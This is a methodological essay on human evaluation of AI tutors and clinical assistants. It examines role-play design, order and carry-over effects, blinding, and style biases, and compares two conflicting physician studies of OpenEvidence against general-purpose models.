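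Actors and reviewers agreed less once the consultations moved to video. Nagda, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations*, hired 15 professional actors for 100 cases and had 20 physicians review the recordings. The reviewers rated AMIE higher than the human doctors on empathy (82% of the maximum score against 71%) and on building a relationship with the patient. The actors saw no significant difference in empathy, and they rated the human doctors higher on rapport and partnership, though not significantly.

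Reviewers gave the AI more credit for warmth than the actors who talked to it did, a different disagreement from the one in tutoring, where reviewers preferred the stricter teacher. In interviews, actors said they preferred the doctors' more natural rhythm of conversation, and some of AMIE's silences had confused patients. Reviewers could recognise kind wording in a recording, but the pauses may have affected the actors more because they sat through them. This explanation is plausible but tentative, since only seven actors were interviewed.

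An actor can wince or limp on camera but can't simulate signs such as jaundice. Nagda and colleagues sorted clinical signs by whether actors could simulate them, and left out skin cases. Good results in such a study are therefore weaker evidence of how a system would perform with patients whose illness shows in ways that nobody can act.

### Therapists as themselves

In *Simulating Couple Conflict*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested a training tool they had built for therapists, in which language models play Alex and Jordan, a couple in conflict. Alex criticises and makes demands, and Jordan withdraws. The 21 licensed therapists in the study did not have to act, because they treated the simulated couple as they would treat real clients. Each therapist spent 15 minutes with the full version of the tool and 15 minutes with a simple one, in random order and without knowing which was which.

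The therapists rated the full version 4.16 out of 5 for overall realism and the simple version 2.71. They were well qualified to judge, because they had worked with couples for an average of almost 11 years and didn't have to imagine how a therapist would react. But the simple version was a weak comparison, because its instructions gave each partner only a name, a place in therapy and a scenario.

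The therapists also thought the full version would train novices better, by 3.95 to 2.62, but here they were judging on behalf of novices. A student in the first week of practice may be lost with a couple who interrupt and accuse each other, even if an experienced therapist enjoys working with them. Letting professionals play themselves solves the acting problem only when the product is meant for people like them, so it can't be used to test a tutor for thirteen-year-olds.

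### Carry-over between conversations

When the same person talks to both agents, the first conversation helps or hinders the second, because the role-player has already explained the problem once, read one tutor's explanation, and learned which questions get useful replies. The first conversation also becomes a point of comparison for the second. One educator in the arena realised how intimidating o3 had been only after talking to Gemini, a comparison that a real pupil with a single tutor would never make.

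The usual remedy is to randomize the order, as the LearnLM, AMIE and couples-therapy studies all did. Suppose teachers would choose tutor B 60% of the time if they came fresh to both tutors, but whichever tutor comes second gains ten percentage points because the role-player has warmed up. B then wins 70% of match-ups when it comes second and 50% when it comes first. With equal numbers in each order, the average is 60%, the same as it would be without the order effect.

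Averaging the results from both orders works only if both tutors gain equally from coming second. Tutor B's questions might reveal the child's misconception, so that the teacher then plays a more forthcoming child with Tutor A. Tutor A's ready-made answer might help B much less. If B would win 60% of comparisons without any order effect, but A gains 15 points from following B and B gains only 5 from following A, then B wins 65% when it comes second and 45% when it comes first. The average is 55%, which is 5 points too low, and collecting more votes would make the estimate more precise without correcting that error.

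This problem also affects reviewers. Researchers can shuffle the order in which reviewers read two transcripts, but the pupil in one will still be better informed because the role-player had already been through the lesson.

A partial check is to compare only the ratings role-players give after their first conversation, before they meet the other tutor. The LearnLM procedure collects these ratings. This check discards half the data and lets differences between strict and lenient raters affect the comparison again, but it avoids carry-over. Another option is to give each role-player two scenarios of similar difficulty, one for each agent, and swap them between role-players. This prevents role-players from reusing facts, but not habits. Google's report on the 2025 arena doesn't break down votes by order, so readers can't tell how large the order effect was or whether it favoured any model.

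### Fatigue and early endings

Role-play is tiring. In December 2024, LearnLM averaged 11 replies of about 174 words per conversation, and GPT-4o averaged about 10 replies of 137 words. A rater comparing the two had to read about 3,300 words while inventing a teenager's side of both conversations. Tired role-players type less and agree sooner, so the second agent gets an easier pupil than the first.

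Random order spreads this harm evenly between the agents but doesn't remove it. Time limits help more directly. AMIE's actors stopped after 20 minutes, and the couples-therapy study fitted both conversations into a 90-minute session, with 40 minutes set aside for questionnaires. None of these studies tested whether its limits kept performances fresh.

A limit can also change what is being tested. When Wang and colleagues had five therapists try their system for 15 minutes each, the simulated couple sometimes argued for so long that the therapists never reached the later stages of a session. The researchers then made the couple calm down after the therapist had tried twice to intervene. That rule may suit a training tool, but real couples don't follow it.

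Google's ten-message minimum guards against lazy role-play, but it also stops role-players from leaving after two messages, as a bored pupil could. If Tutor B's questions would drive away a third of real pupils, the role-players standing in for those pupils would still have to send five replies each.

### Staying in character

The persona, plan, training and quiz are all meant to keep role-players in character. Google asked reviewers whether the person playing the student had followed the persona, and according to their averaged ratings, this happened in 93.2% of transcripts. That is good evidence that the role-players roughly followed the scenario. It doesn't show that real pupils behave like the personas, or that the training or the quiz helped, since nobody did the task without them.

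The plans sometimes pull role-players out of character. One tells a nervous mathematics student to see whether the tutor notices their emotional unsteadiness, which is an examiner's task. Some role-players were eager to act as examiners. One reported that Gemini was "absolutely not going to be bullied by me into giving up the answers", and seems to have been testing whether the tutor would give in rather than trying to get the homework done, as a pupil would. Resistance to pressure is worth testing, but role-players who are looking for weaknesses will probably push harder than most children would. A plan can avoid this by describing what the student wants and leaving out how the tutor should respond.

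### Professionals who know too much

A mathematics teacher playing a student can pretend to believe that a quarter is more than a third but can't forget why it isn't. Google's May 2024 report warned that experts may not ask naive questions. They may also rate a muddled explanation highly because it doesn't confuse them. Writing the misconception and the wrong answers into the scenario helps, but it covers only the mistakes that the scenario's author thought of. One of Google's medical scenarios, for example, has the role-player make a deliberate mistake in a quiz.

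Researchers can instead recruit role-players who are closer to the real users. In a small follow-up to the main LearnLM tests, 18 medical students played the learners in 50 medical scenarios, and nine physician educators reviewed the conversations. The students leaned towards LearnLM over Gemini 1.5 Pro, but not decisively, while the physicians consistently preferred it. These results resemble those with expert role-players, which gives mild support for using experts. The students' weaker preference may reflect the small number of votes, since there were only 290 conversations, and the students were still following a script. Using real novices carries a different risk, because they are less likely to notice when a tutor is wrong.

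Role-players with medical knowledge can hide an agent's weaknesses. The actors in the original AMIE study were medical students, junior doctors and nurse practitioners, who know how to describe a pain in terms that a doctor finds useful. When Tu and colleagues ran separate tests with simulated patients, AMIE's diagnoses were less accurate for those with low English literacy. An actor with clinical training would be unlikely to expose that weakness unless the scenario specified such a patient. Nagda and colleagues later used professional actors, but nobody has published a direct comparison of the two kinds of actor on the same cases.

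## Choosing the questions: two clinician studies with opposite results

A win rate is an average over the questions or scenarios in a test, so it applies only to users who bring a similar mix. Suppose Tutor B beats Tutor A in 70% of match-ups about misconceptions, such as the one about quarters and thirds, but in only 40% of those where a pupil wants finished homework checked. If four-fifths of the scenarios concern misconceptions, B wins 64% overall. Reducing that share to a fifth lowers B's win rate to 46%, so the school buys A, even though the tutors and the teachers' preferences are the same.

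In June 2026, two blinded studies with physicians reached opposite conclusions about OpenEvidence, an AI tool that answers clinicians' questions from the medical literature. One took its questions from a hospital's general-purpose model and found that general models gave better answers, while the other took its questions from OpenEvidence and found that OpenEvidence did.

### Where questions come from

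Scenario writers can deliberately test rare or awkward situations, such as a pupil trying to talk the tutor into doing the homework. They also decide how often each situation appears in the test. Google's 49 tutoring scenarios can show which model better handles the situations they cover, but the result in a real school would depend on how common each situation is there.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items that many researchers reuse. MedQA, for example, has multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, and OpenAI's HealthBench has health conversations with criteria for grading the reply. Reuse makes studies easier to compare, but the items may be in a model's training data, a problem called contamination. Exam questions also differ from what clinicians ask. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes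 an analysis of 270 million queries to OpenEvidence, of which only 13.9% concerned diagnosis. A summary on the French-language site iamedicale, *OpenEvidence* (2026), reports that 33.1% concerned treatment and that most published evaluations test diagnosis or exam knowledge. Three of the researchers who did the analysis work for OpenEvidence.

Logged queries are closest to real use, but each log contains only what people chose to ask that product. Adam Rodman, a physician interviewed in *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence and takes tricky cases to a general model. If many clinicians do the same, each product's log will mostly contain the questions its users already trust it with, and a test built from that log will probably favour that product.

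Raters can also bring their own questions, as MedArena's clinicians do. This keeps the questions relevant to them but doesn't guarantee a fair test. In Doximity's *Physician Ratings of Clinical AI Tools* (2026), paid physicians put their own questions to the company's DoxGPT and to another tool of their choice. They picked DoxGPT in 61% of 1,315 comparisons and OpenEvidence in 26%. They had typed the questions into each product themselves, so they knew which one they were voting for.

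### General models win on a hospital's queries

*Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) used only benchmark items. A reviewer for *Nature Medicine* objected that no physician had judged any answers blind. According to the journal's *Peer Review File*, the team at NYU Langone Health responded by sampling 100 queries that clinicians had typed into the hospital system's private version of GPT during routine care, and recruiting 12 American physicians to judge the answers. *Nature Medicine* published the expanded study in June 2026 as *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks*.

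The physicians scored answers from six systems without knowing which system had written them. Three randomly assigned physicians scored each answer from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, which produced 1,800 sets of scores. The general models averaged 3.62 (Gemini 3.1 Pro), 3.54 (GPT-5.2) and 3.52 (Claude Opus 4.6). The clinical tools averaged 3.24 (OpenEvidence) and 3.17 (UpToDate Expert AI). Google's AI search summaries, included as a baseline, averaged 3.27. All 12 physicians ranked the general models above the clinical tools. The systems did not differ significantly in how often physicians flagged invented facts or harmful content.

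OpenEvidence did worst on clarity, averaging 2.84. If the overall score is a plain average of the four criteria, OpenEvidence averaged about 3.37 on the other three, so clarity explains some of its deficit but probably not all. The team also sorted the physicians' optional comments on low-scoring answers, and 13 of the 18 complaints about disorganised writing were about OpenEvidence.

The general models also led on both benchmarks. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* reports that OpenEvidence answered 89.6% of the MedQA questions correctly, compared with 90.2% for Claude and 97.4% for Gemini. On HealthBench, graded by a panel of language models, OpenEvidence scored 62.6 out of 100 and GPT-5.2 scored 88.

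### OpenEvidence wins on its own queries

Three days after the NYU article appeared, OpenEvidence asked another group of researchers to run a head-to-head test, according to *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (Palmer, 2026). Jean Feng, a biostatistician at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), led the resulting study.

The UCSF study drew on queries that American physicians had sent to OpenEvidence between 7 and 14 June 2026. It left out follow-up questions, queries in other languages, and tasks such as translation and summarising. It sampled 100 queries from each of 36 specialties, half with patient details and half without, and had a language model reword them slightly to protect privacy. Equal sampling gives small specialties more weight than they have in OpenEvidence's actual usage, where internists and family doctors are among the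 heaviest users. Because of this and the exclusions, the final set of 620 questions does not represent OpenEvidence's traffic as a whole.

OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 physicians, of whom 5,025 were active users and 6,975 had never had an account. Only 214 responded and 149 completed the study, 78 of them users and 71 non-users. The study compared OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 on questions matched to each physician's specialty. For each question, it drew two systems at random, OpenEvidence more often than the others, and showed their answers side by side in random order with identical formatting. Physicians made 1,156 comparisons on the OpenEvidence queries and 389 on 187 HealthBench questions, about ten per physician.

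For each pair, they said which answer was more accurate, more useful for care, better sourced, easier to verify and more complete. They answered each question on a five-point scale from "A is much better" through "about equal" to "B is much better". The main analysis used the 100 physicians who saw plain text without citations. The table gives each system's win difference against the other three, in percentage points.

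| | OpenEvidence | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +24.7 | −2.1 | −1.5 | −21.1 |
| Clinical utility | +29.6 | +3.5 | −13.7 | −19.4 |
| Source quality | +38.8 | −2.7 | −14.1 | −22.1 |
| Verifiability | +26.2 | +0.5 | −8.6 | −18.0 |
| Completeness | +30.9 | +3.1 | −3.8 | −30.2 |

OpenEvidence's lead is very unlikely to be due to chance. Its lead on accuracy, for example, has a 95% confidence interval of 18.4 to 30.8 points. When the researchers counted only "much better" as a win, the lead shrank to between 10 and 20 points but remained significant on all five dimensions.

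The study also checked whether longer answers, loyal users or the choice of queries had produced the result. These are OpenEvidence's win differences in those checks:

| | Accuracy | Clinical utility | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence's answer was longer | +35.9 | +43.6 | +54.6 |
| OpenEvidence's answer was shorter | +17.2 | +22.3 | +12.1 |
| Raters who use OpenEvidence | +33.8 | +41.2 | +44.3 |
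| Raters who don't use it | +22.6 | +28.7 | +30.6 |
| HealthBench questions only | +14.1 | +24.7 | +18.8 |

The first four rows include physicians who saw citations, so they aren't directly comparable with the main results. Length clearly mattered, especially for completeness, but OpenEvidence still won when its answer was shorter, which none of the general models did. OpenEvidence users liked its answers more than non-users did, perhaps because they were used to the style, but non-users preferred them too. The HealthBench result is particularly useful because those questions didn't come from OpenEvidence.

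### How far the physicians agreed

When two physicians in the UCSF study compared the same two answers, their ratings fell within one scale point of each other 74% to 77% of the time, but weighted kappa was only 0.09 to 0.38. The study's description of this agreement as moderate to high is too generous.

Two raters can easily land within one point of each other on a five-point scale by chance. A physician who votes "about equal" agrees, by this measure, both with a colleague who finds A somewhat better and with one who finds B somewhat better. Suppose physicians chose "about equal" 40% of the time, each "somewhat better" option 25% and each "much better" option 5%. Two physicians voting at random in those proportions would land within one point of each other 74% of the time. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, and the resulting values would count as slight to fair by common rules of thumb.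 The values are also imprecise because, with about two ratings per question spread over six possible pairings, probably only a hundred or so pairs of ratings could be compared.

Agreement in the NYU study was no better. Scores fell within one point of each other 89% to 95% of the time, but most answers scored 3 or 4 on a four-point scale, so much of that agreement could be due to chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa corrects for chance, was only 0.10 to 0.20.

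Low agreement can't explain why the two studies contradict each other, though. Random disagreement would make a real lead look smaller, but would be very unlikely to produce a large lead for the wrong side.

### The public dispute

Spichak reports that OpenEvidence asked *Nature Medicine* to retract the NYU article and apologise. The company said that the general models had trained on the benchmark answers. It also alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest, saying that the researchers had asked for access to its software to build a competing product and published the study after it refused. Eric Oermann, the senior author, replied that the team stood by its results and had disclosed its interests as the hospital and journal required. Spichak notes that the team first submitted the article on 1 December 2025, so the work was well under way by then, but this doesn't settle the allegation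 about motive without the date of the access request.

The complaint about contamination is reasonable for MedQA and HealthBench, which are public, but not for the 100 hospital queries, which had never been published. According to Palmer, OpenEvidence objected that the team hadn't clearly explained how it chose those queries. UpToDate criticised the sample as small and impossible to reproduce. The team released its scoring guide and some example questions but not the full set, so outsiders can't check whether the selection was fair. Two experts who had no part in the study, Rodman and the MIT researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi, still told Spichak that the hospital queries were the most compelling part of the study. Ghassemi also thought that physicians' overall impressions would favour general models because those models write more fluently.

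### What could explain the reversal

The number of raters is the weakest explanation for the opposite results. If physicians in general were evenly split, all 12 members of a panel would favour the general models only about once in 4,000 panels. The 12 physicians in the smaller study could still share a local preference, since the UCSF study describes them as coming from a single institution. The UCSF study's 149 physicians may be unusual too, because they were the 1.2% who completed a survey sent by OpenEvidence.

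Newer general models don't explain the result either, unless they were worse than the older ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro, tested in a preview version at NYU, finished ahead of OpenEvidence in the first study and behind it in the second. OpenEvidence itself may have improved between February, when the NYU team collected its answers to the hospital queries, and June. It has no public version number, so people outside the company can't check whether it changed.

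The two studies also collected answers differently. The NYU team typed each query into OpenEvidence's website by hand because the company had not given them access to its API, which lets software send queries directly. The UCSF team had API access and used it partly because copying from the website can damage formatting or cut text off. If that happened at NYU, it could explain some of the complaints about disorganised writing. A reviewer suggested matching the length or format of answers across systems, but the NYU team declined because layout is part of what clinicians get from a product. That is a good reason when comparing products, but leaving these differences in place makes it harder to identify the cause of a low clarity score.

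When Palmer asked about the conflicting results, both Feng and Oermann pointed to the questions as a possible reason. Oermann said that NYU physicians asked short questions, while the questions in the UCSF study were far longer. The 20 randomly chosen examples published with the UCSF study don't fit that description well. None is longer than about 30 words, and one is "Management of pelvic inflammatory disease".

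A more serious problem with this explanation is that both studies used HealthBench questions, yet the winner on them changed. The general models won on all three sets of questions at NYU, and OpenEvidence won on both sets in the UCSF study. The source of the questions probably affects the size of the lead, since OpenEvidence's advantage was smaller on HealthBench than on its own queries. It may even reverse the result on hospital queries, which the UCSF physicians never saw. But the HealthBench results suggest that something else differed too. The grading is an obvious candidate, since language models did it at NYU and physicians did it in the UCSF study.

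The NYU graders for the hospital queries were also physicians, but they scored answers one at a time instead of comparing them. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods with practising lawyers, using AI-written legal work at three deliberately different levels of quality. Comparisons recovered the intended order substantially better than rubric scores did, with an average rank correlation of 0.908. This is a reason to trust comparisons more, but a less sensitive method would normally make a difference harder to detect rather than reverse it.

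The two methods could produce opposite results if they rewarded different things. The NYU physicians rated clarity, OpenEvidence's weakest point. The UCSF physicians were not asked about clarity, but were asked about sources and ease of checking, which are central to OpenEvidence's design. These differences can't fully explain the opposite results, because OpenEvidence also won on accuracy and completeness, which both studies measured in some form. But a physician who sees two answers together may notice a missing drug interaction that they would not have thought of when reading either answer alone.

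Specialty matching may still explain the opposite results, because physicians outside their field may be more easily swayed by a fluent answer, and the UCSF study reports no such matching at NYU. But many questions come from people outside the relevant specialty. The iamedicale summary puts the share of OpenEvidence queries outside the asker's own field at 35% to 88%, depending on the specialty. Specialists may therefore be the right judges of accuracy but less reliable judges of what helps the person asking. Neither study had specialists and non-specialists rate the same answers.

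OpenEvidence's involvement is the hardest factor to assess. The company supplied the queries, helped plan the data collection, ran the survey and paid the physicians. None of the researchers works for the company, and the statistician specified the analysis in advance and carried it out without knowing which system was which. These precautions protect the analysis, but they can't show whether the company's log was sampled fairly or whether the API gave the same answers clinicians get. There is no evidence of manipulation, and the researchers have published the questions, answers and ratings.

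### A test that could settle it

A crossed design would vary the disputed factors separately. Researchers would take queries from both logs and collect one answer to each from every system, on the same day and by the same access method. They would randomly assign physicians to score answers one at a time or compare them in pairs, using the same criteria. Each physician would get some questions inside their specialty and some outside it. An organisation with no stake in the result would sample the queries and recruit the physicians.

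If OpenEvidence led by 25 points on its own queries and trailed by 25 on the hospital's, whichever way physicians rated the answers, the source of the questions would explain the conflict. If it led on both sets of queries when physicians compared answers, but trailed on both when they scored them, the explanation would be the rating method. If it led only among specialists, that would suggest matching was the cause. If it led in every case, the most likely explanations would be the NYU team's method of collecting answers or a change in the product.

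Testing a third set of queries, drawn from outside both products, would show which result is more typical. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a safety benchmark, offers a model for such a set because its cases come from real requests for specialist advice. Palmer reports results from July 2026 in which four clinical tools, including OpenEvidence, made severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for general models. These results favor the clinical tools on safety, but they don't measure which answers physicians prefer.

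Part of the crossed design would take little work to run now. The UCSF answers are public, so a dozen physicians could score them one at a time with the NYU guide. The NYU team could ask specialists to compare its stored answers in pairs. Either test would change how physicians rated the answers but keep the same questions and systems.

Even the full design would cover only single answers, as both studies did, so it wouldn't show how well the systems handle a physician's follow-up questions.

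## Hiding which system is which

A test isn't blind if raters can still identify the systems after the names are removed. A regular user of tutor A, for example, may recognise it from its opening line. Features such as formatting can also win votes from raters who don't know which system they are reading. If tutor A's explanations have headings and bold type and tutor B's are plain paragraphs, A may look better organised than it is.

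| Feature | How it can reveal or favour a system | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Order or side of the screen | Raters may lean towards the first or last thing they see | Random order, or each order equally often |
| Length | Longer answers look more thorough, and some systems always write more | The same length limit for both, or separate results for longer and shorter answers |
| Formatting | Headings, bold type and emoji catch the eye and differ between products | Identical rendering, if necessary as plain text |
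| Citations | References look authoritative, and a product may favour particular sources | One citation style for both, or versions with and without citations |
| Response delay | A fast or slow reply can give a system away and affect how raters judge its text | The same delay and display speed for both |
| Voice | A familiar voice identifies a product, and a pleasant one wins votes | One synthetic voice for both |
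| Stock phrases | Regular users recognise a system's habits | Instructions not to mention its name or maker, and a search for both before raters see the text |

### Order, length and wording

The side of the screen an answer appears on seems to have little effect on how people vote. In *What Wins a Vote*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed votes from compar:IA, a public arena run by the French government. The answer labelled A won 49.94% of the votes that named a winner. The figure was 49.2% on the site described in *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), where researchers compare answers about scientific literature.

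Randomizing the order of the two systems takes no extra effort, so every test should do it, but a small test should also make sure each system comes first equally often. If a coin toss decided the order in each of 50 comparisons, one system would come first at least 30 times in about one test in five. In *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (2026), two experts compared 50 pairs of hospital summaries. Each system came first equally often for each expert, and the second expert saw every pair in the opposite order to the first.

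Length has a much stronger association with votes. The longer answer won 72% of 999 decisive votes in *RSI Arena* (2026) and 60.2% of comparisons in *PRIMEAPE* (2026). Longer answers usually contain more, so these figures don't show that people like length for its own sake. A length limit removes the difference in length but may also cut content that a rater would have valued.

Wording is the hardest feature to hide. According to *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), a trained classifier can identify which model wrote a text with high accuracy, and does better than chance from the first few words. Teachers may not match the classifier, but those who use a model regularly may notice the same habits. Having another model rewrite both answers would disguise the wording, but raters would then be judging the rewriter's prose too. As a milder remedy, Zhao and colleagues told the models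 to write plain text, then had another model make the formatting consistent.

### Speed and voice

*Worth the Wait* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that delivery affects votes. When a visitor to compar:IA typed a prompt that a model had already answered, the site decided at random whether to generate a new answer, which appeared gradually, or to show the stored one all at once. The same text won 57% of its decisive votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared at once. Voters also called it less complete and more often incorrect when it appeared at once, so reading their comments would not have shown that delivery was affecting their votes.

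The evidence on waiting is less consistent. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) assigned 240 people to a chatbot that began its replies after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. People with the shortest wait rated the replies as less thoughtful and less useful. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) reports that longer delays made animated characters seem less competent in spoken conversations. Chen and colleagues detected no effect on votes when gradually appearing answers took longer than usual. Because the direction of the effect varies, an analyst can't reliably correct for delay afterwards, so matching it during the test is safer. Tan and colleagues used software that holds back each reply until a fixed time has passed, then displays it at a constant 25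 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second.

Matching the agents' delays means slowing the faster one, which hides a difference in speed that users care about. Chen and colleagues estimate that each doubling of the first wait lowered the chance of a follow-up question by 1.3 percentage points. The write-up of a test with matched delays should therefore also give each agent's normal speed.

An agent's voice can reveal which system it is. Giving both agents the same synthetic voice works well if each agent writes text that separate software reads aloud. But some models produce speech directly, and replacing their voice also removes their pauses and intonation, which may be why a rater prefers them.

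### Citations as clue and merit

Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, studied public votes on AI systems that search the web. Their estimates imply that, between two otherwise equal answers, a typical surplus of citations that supported their claims raised an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 57%, and a surplus of irrelevant citations raised it by the same amount. Lay voters seem to reward citations without checking them, which is a good argument for hiding citations from these voters.

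SciArena's voters were researchers, and they behaved differently. Having more supporting citations than its rival raised an answer's chance of winning to about 54%, while having more irrelevant or contradictory ones lowered it to 46%. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), another analysis of SciArena votes, found that people preferred more varied citations but fewer of them. Hiding citations from such raters would remove evidence they know how to use and penalise a system that chooses its sources well.

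*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues at UCSF, 2026) tested answers both with and without citations because the sources could reveal the product. OpenEvidence's lead on ease of checking was 26 points without citations and 60 with them. The wider lead could mean that physicians found the citations useful or that they recognised OpenEvidence. Asking the physicians to guess which system wrote each answer would have helped to separate these explanations.

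### Asking raters to guess

Clinical trials sometimes check blinding by asking patients which treatment they think they received. Petroff, Bacak and colleagues (2024), in *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials*, propose a measure that also suits preference tests. Suppose 200 teachers each compare one pair of conversations, with tutor A first for half of them, and then say which conversation came from A. When A really is first, 70 of 100 teachers say so. When B is first, 50 of 100 still say that A is. The index is the difference:

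0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20

A value of 0 means that guesses are unrelated to which system is which, and 1 means that everyone recognises the systems. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.06 to 0.33, so some teachers could probably tell which system was which.

Subtracting matters because people may favour one guess for reasons unrelated to the truth. In one acupuncture trial, 33 of 44 patients who received real acupuncture believed it was real, but so did 36 of 45 who received a sham. The index is −0.05, which gives no sign that patients could tell which treatment they had received. The widely used Bang index suggests that blinding failed in the same trial, because it is based on the assumption that blinded people choose each answer equally often. The older James index can't distinguish random guessing from a case where half the patients guess correctly and the other half say they don't know,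 because it is 0.5 in both.

Petroff and colleagues advise against offering "I don't know" as an answer. In a heart trial that some of them were running, 29% of patients chose it at one hospital and 72% at another. The difference probably reflects how staff asked the question.

Deciding when to ask raters to guess which system is which is harder in a preference test than in a drug trial. Petroff and colleagues want patients to guess before the treatment has had time to work, but raters see the agent's work from the start. A teacher who believes that B is the best tutor on the market may assume that whichever conversation they liked was B's. If B really is better, such guesses will be right more often than chance even if nobody recognised either system. But asking before the vote encourages raters to think about brands while they choose. In *MedCaseAgent* (2026), 32 clinicians compared AI-written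 case reports with published ones. For each pair, they guessed the authorship and chose the stronger report, so either answer could have influenced the other.

A separate group of teachers who only guess would avoid both problems. The analyst can then compare B's win rate among the voters in match-ups that the guessers identified correctly with its win rate in those they got wrong. If B wins 65% of both, recognition is unlikely to explain its lead. If B wins 75% of the first and 52% of the second, recognition may be responsible, but B may also be easiest to recognise when it teaches best. The guessers' reasons can help to distinguish these explanations. "It mentioned its own name" points to a leak that the organisers can fix, whereas "it kept asking the child questions" describes the teaching itself.

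### MedArena

For each clinician's question, MedArena draws two of 12 models at random. Both answers appear gradually at the same time. The voting buttons appear only when both answers have finished, and they offer the same choices as Chatbot Arena's. About 20% of conversations ran to several turns before the vote. The site asks clinicians outside the United States for their credentials but does not verify them. Of the users who gave their credentials, more than 84% were doctors, and 62% of the clinicians had at least five years of licensed experience.

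Wu and colleagues report that clinicians spent an average of two and a half minutes on each pair, and contrast this with the few seconds typical of public arenas, but the median was only 55 seconds. Preferred answers had a median length of 4,386 characters and rejected ones 3,804, so a typical pair contains about 1,300 words and takes around five minutes to read. Unless clinicians read much of the text while it was still appearing, many must have skimmed, which gives headings and bold type more influence.

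The 1,571 votes produced these Bradley–Terry ratings, with and without an adjustment for style:

| Model | Rating | Style-adjusted rating |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1139 | 1093 |
| GPT-4o | 1119 | 1110 |
| Perplexity Sonar (Llama 3.1) | 1041 | 1051 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1031 | 1023 |
| o3-mini | 1011 | 1022 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1004 | 995 |
| o1 | 987 | 994 |
| Llama 3.2 90B Vision | 976 | 964 |
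| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 882 | 932 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 810 | 823 |

The table omits Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5, which were added later and received fewer votes. Wu and colleagues do rank Gemini 2.5 Pro second in their text. On the usual scale, a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one, so with an unadjusted gap of 20 points between the top two models in the table, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking would be expected to beat GPT-4o about 53% of the time.

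### Adjusting for style

The adjustment comes from LMSYS's *Does style matter* (2024), an analysis by the group behind Chatbot Arena. It adds the differences in style between two answers to the difference in strength between the models:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−s))

s = (a − b) + w₁ × length + w₂ × lists + w₃ × bold

Here a and b are the models' strengths, and each w is a weight for how strongly a feature is associated with winning. If every weight is zero, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula. For length, the analyst subtracts B's length from A's and divides by their sum, so that 20 words against 40 counts as a far bigger difference than 500 against 520. The analyst treats lists and bold text the same way, then rescales each feature so that one unit is a typical difference (one standard deviation). Finally, the analyst finds the strengths and weights that make the votes most probable.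 Wu and colleagues also included headings and the presence of citations.

In MedArena, the weight for bold text was 0.63 and the weight for lists was −0.40, both statistically significant. Between equally strong models, one more unit of bold text would raise a model's chance of winning to 65%, and one more unit of lists would lower it to 40%. Bold text and lists often occur together, so the weight of each depends on what else the statistical model includes, and the negative weight for lists may not mean that clinicians dislike them. In the compar:IA votes, Zilinskas and colleagues found that a typical surplus of list items was associated with 16.8% higher odds of winning when tested alone, 6.6% higher odds when tested alongside other formatting, and a non-significant 1.7% once they had added length and language.

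The same overlap helps explain the result on length. Preferred answers were significantly longer than rejected ones, but length was not significant in the joint model, where bold text and the models' own strengths account for some of the same votes. Its weight was 0.12, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.32. SciArena's estimate, from more than 20,000 votes, was a similar 0.14, so MedArena may have too few votes to detect an effect of that size. The evidence is too weak to support Wu and colleagues' conclusion that length doesn't contribute meaningfully to perceived quality.

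The ratings before and after adjustment correlate at 0.96, even though the top-ranked model changes, because the correlation depends mostly on the wide gaps between strong and weak models. In the table, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking goes from 20 points ahead of GPT-4o to 17 behind. In the text, Gemini 2.5 Pro takes first place and Flash Thinking drops to third, which fits the table if GPT-4o is second. The margins of error on the top two ratings are roughly ±30 to 50 points, so MedArena identifies a leading group but not a winner. The largest change is lower in the ranking, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet gains 50 points, which suggests that its presentation had lost it votes.

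Adjusting for length can mislead when longer answers are better because of the detail they add. Suppose model A beats model B in 75% of match-ups because its answers explain how to change a drug's dose for patients with kidney disease, which makes them one unit longer. If the weight for length is 0.6, the adjustment reduces A's advantage in log-odds from 1.1 to 0.5, which predicts a win rate of only 62% at equal length. But A's answers could only be that short if they left out the advice that won the votes. The same adjustment would be right if the extra text were padding, and it is impossible to tell from the votes alone whether it is. In MedArena, about a third of the 153 written reasons for a vote concerned depth and detail. Arena similarly warns about its adjustment for emotional tone, since better answers may also have a more positive tone.

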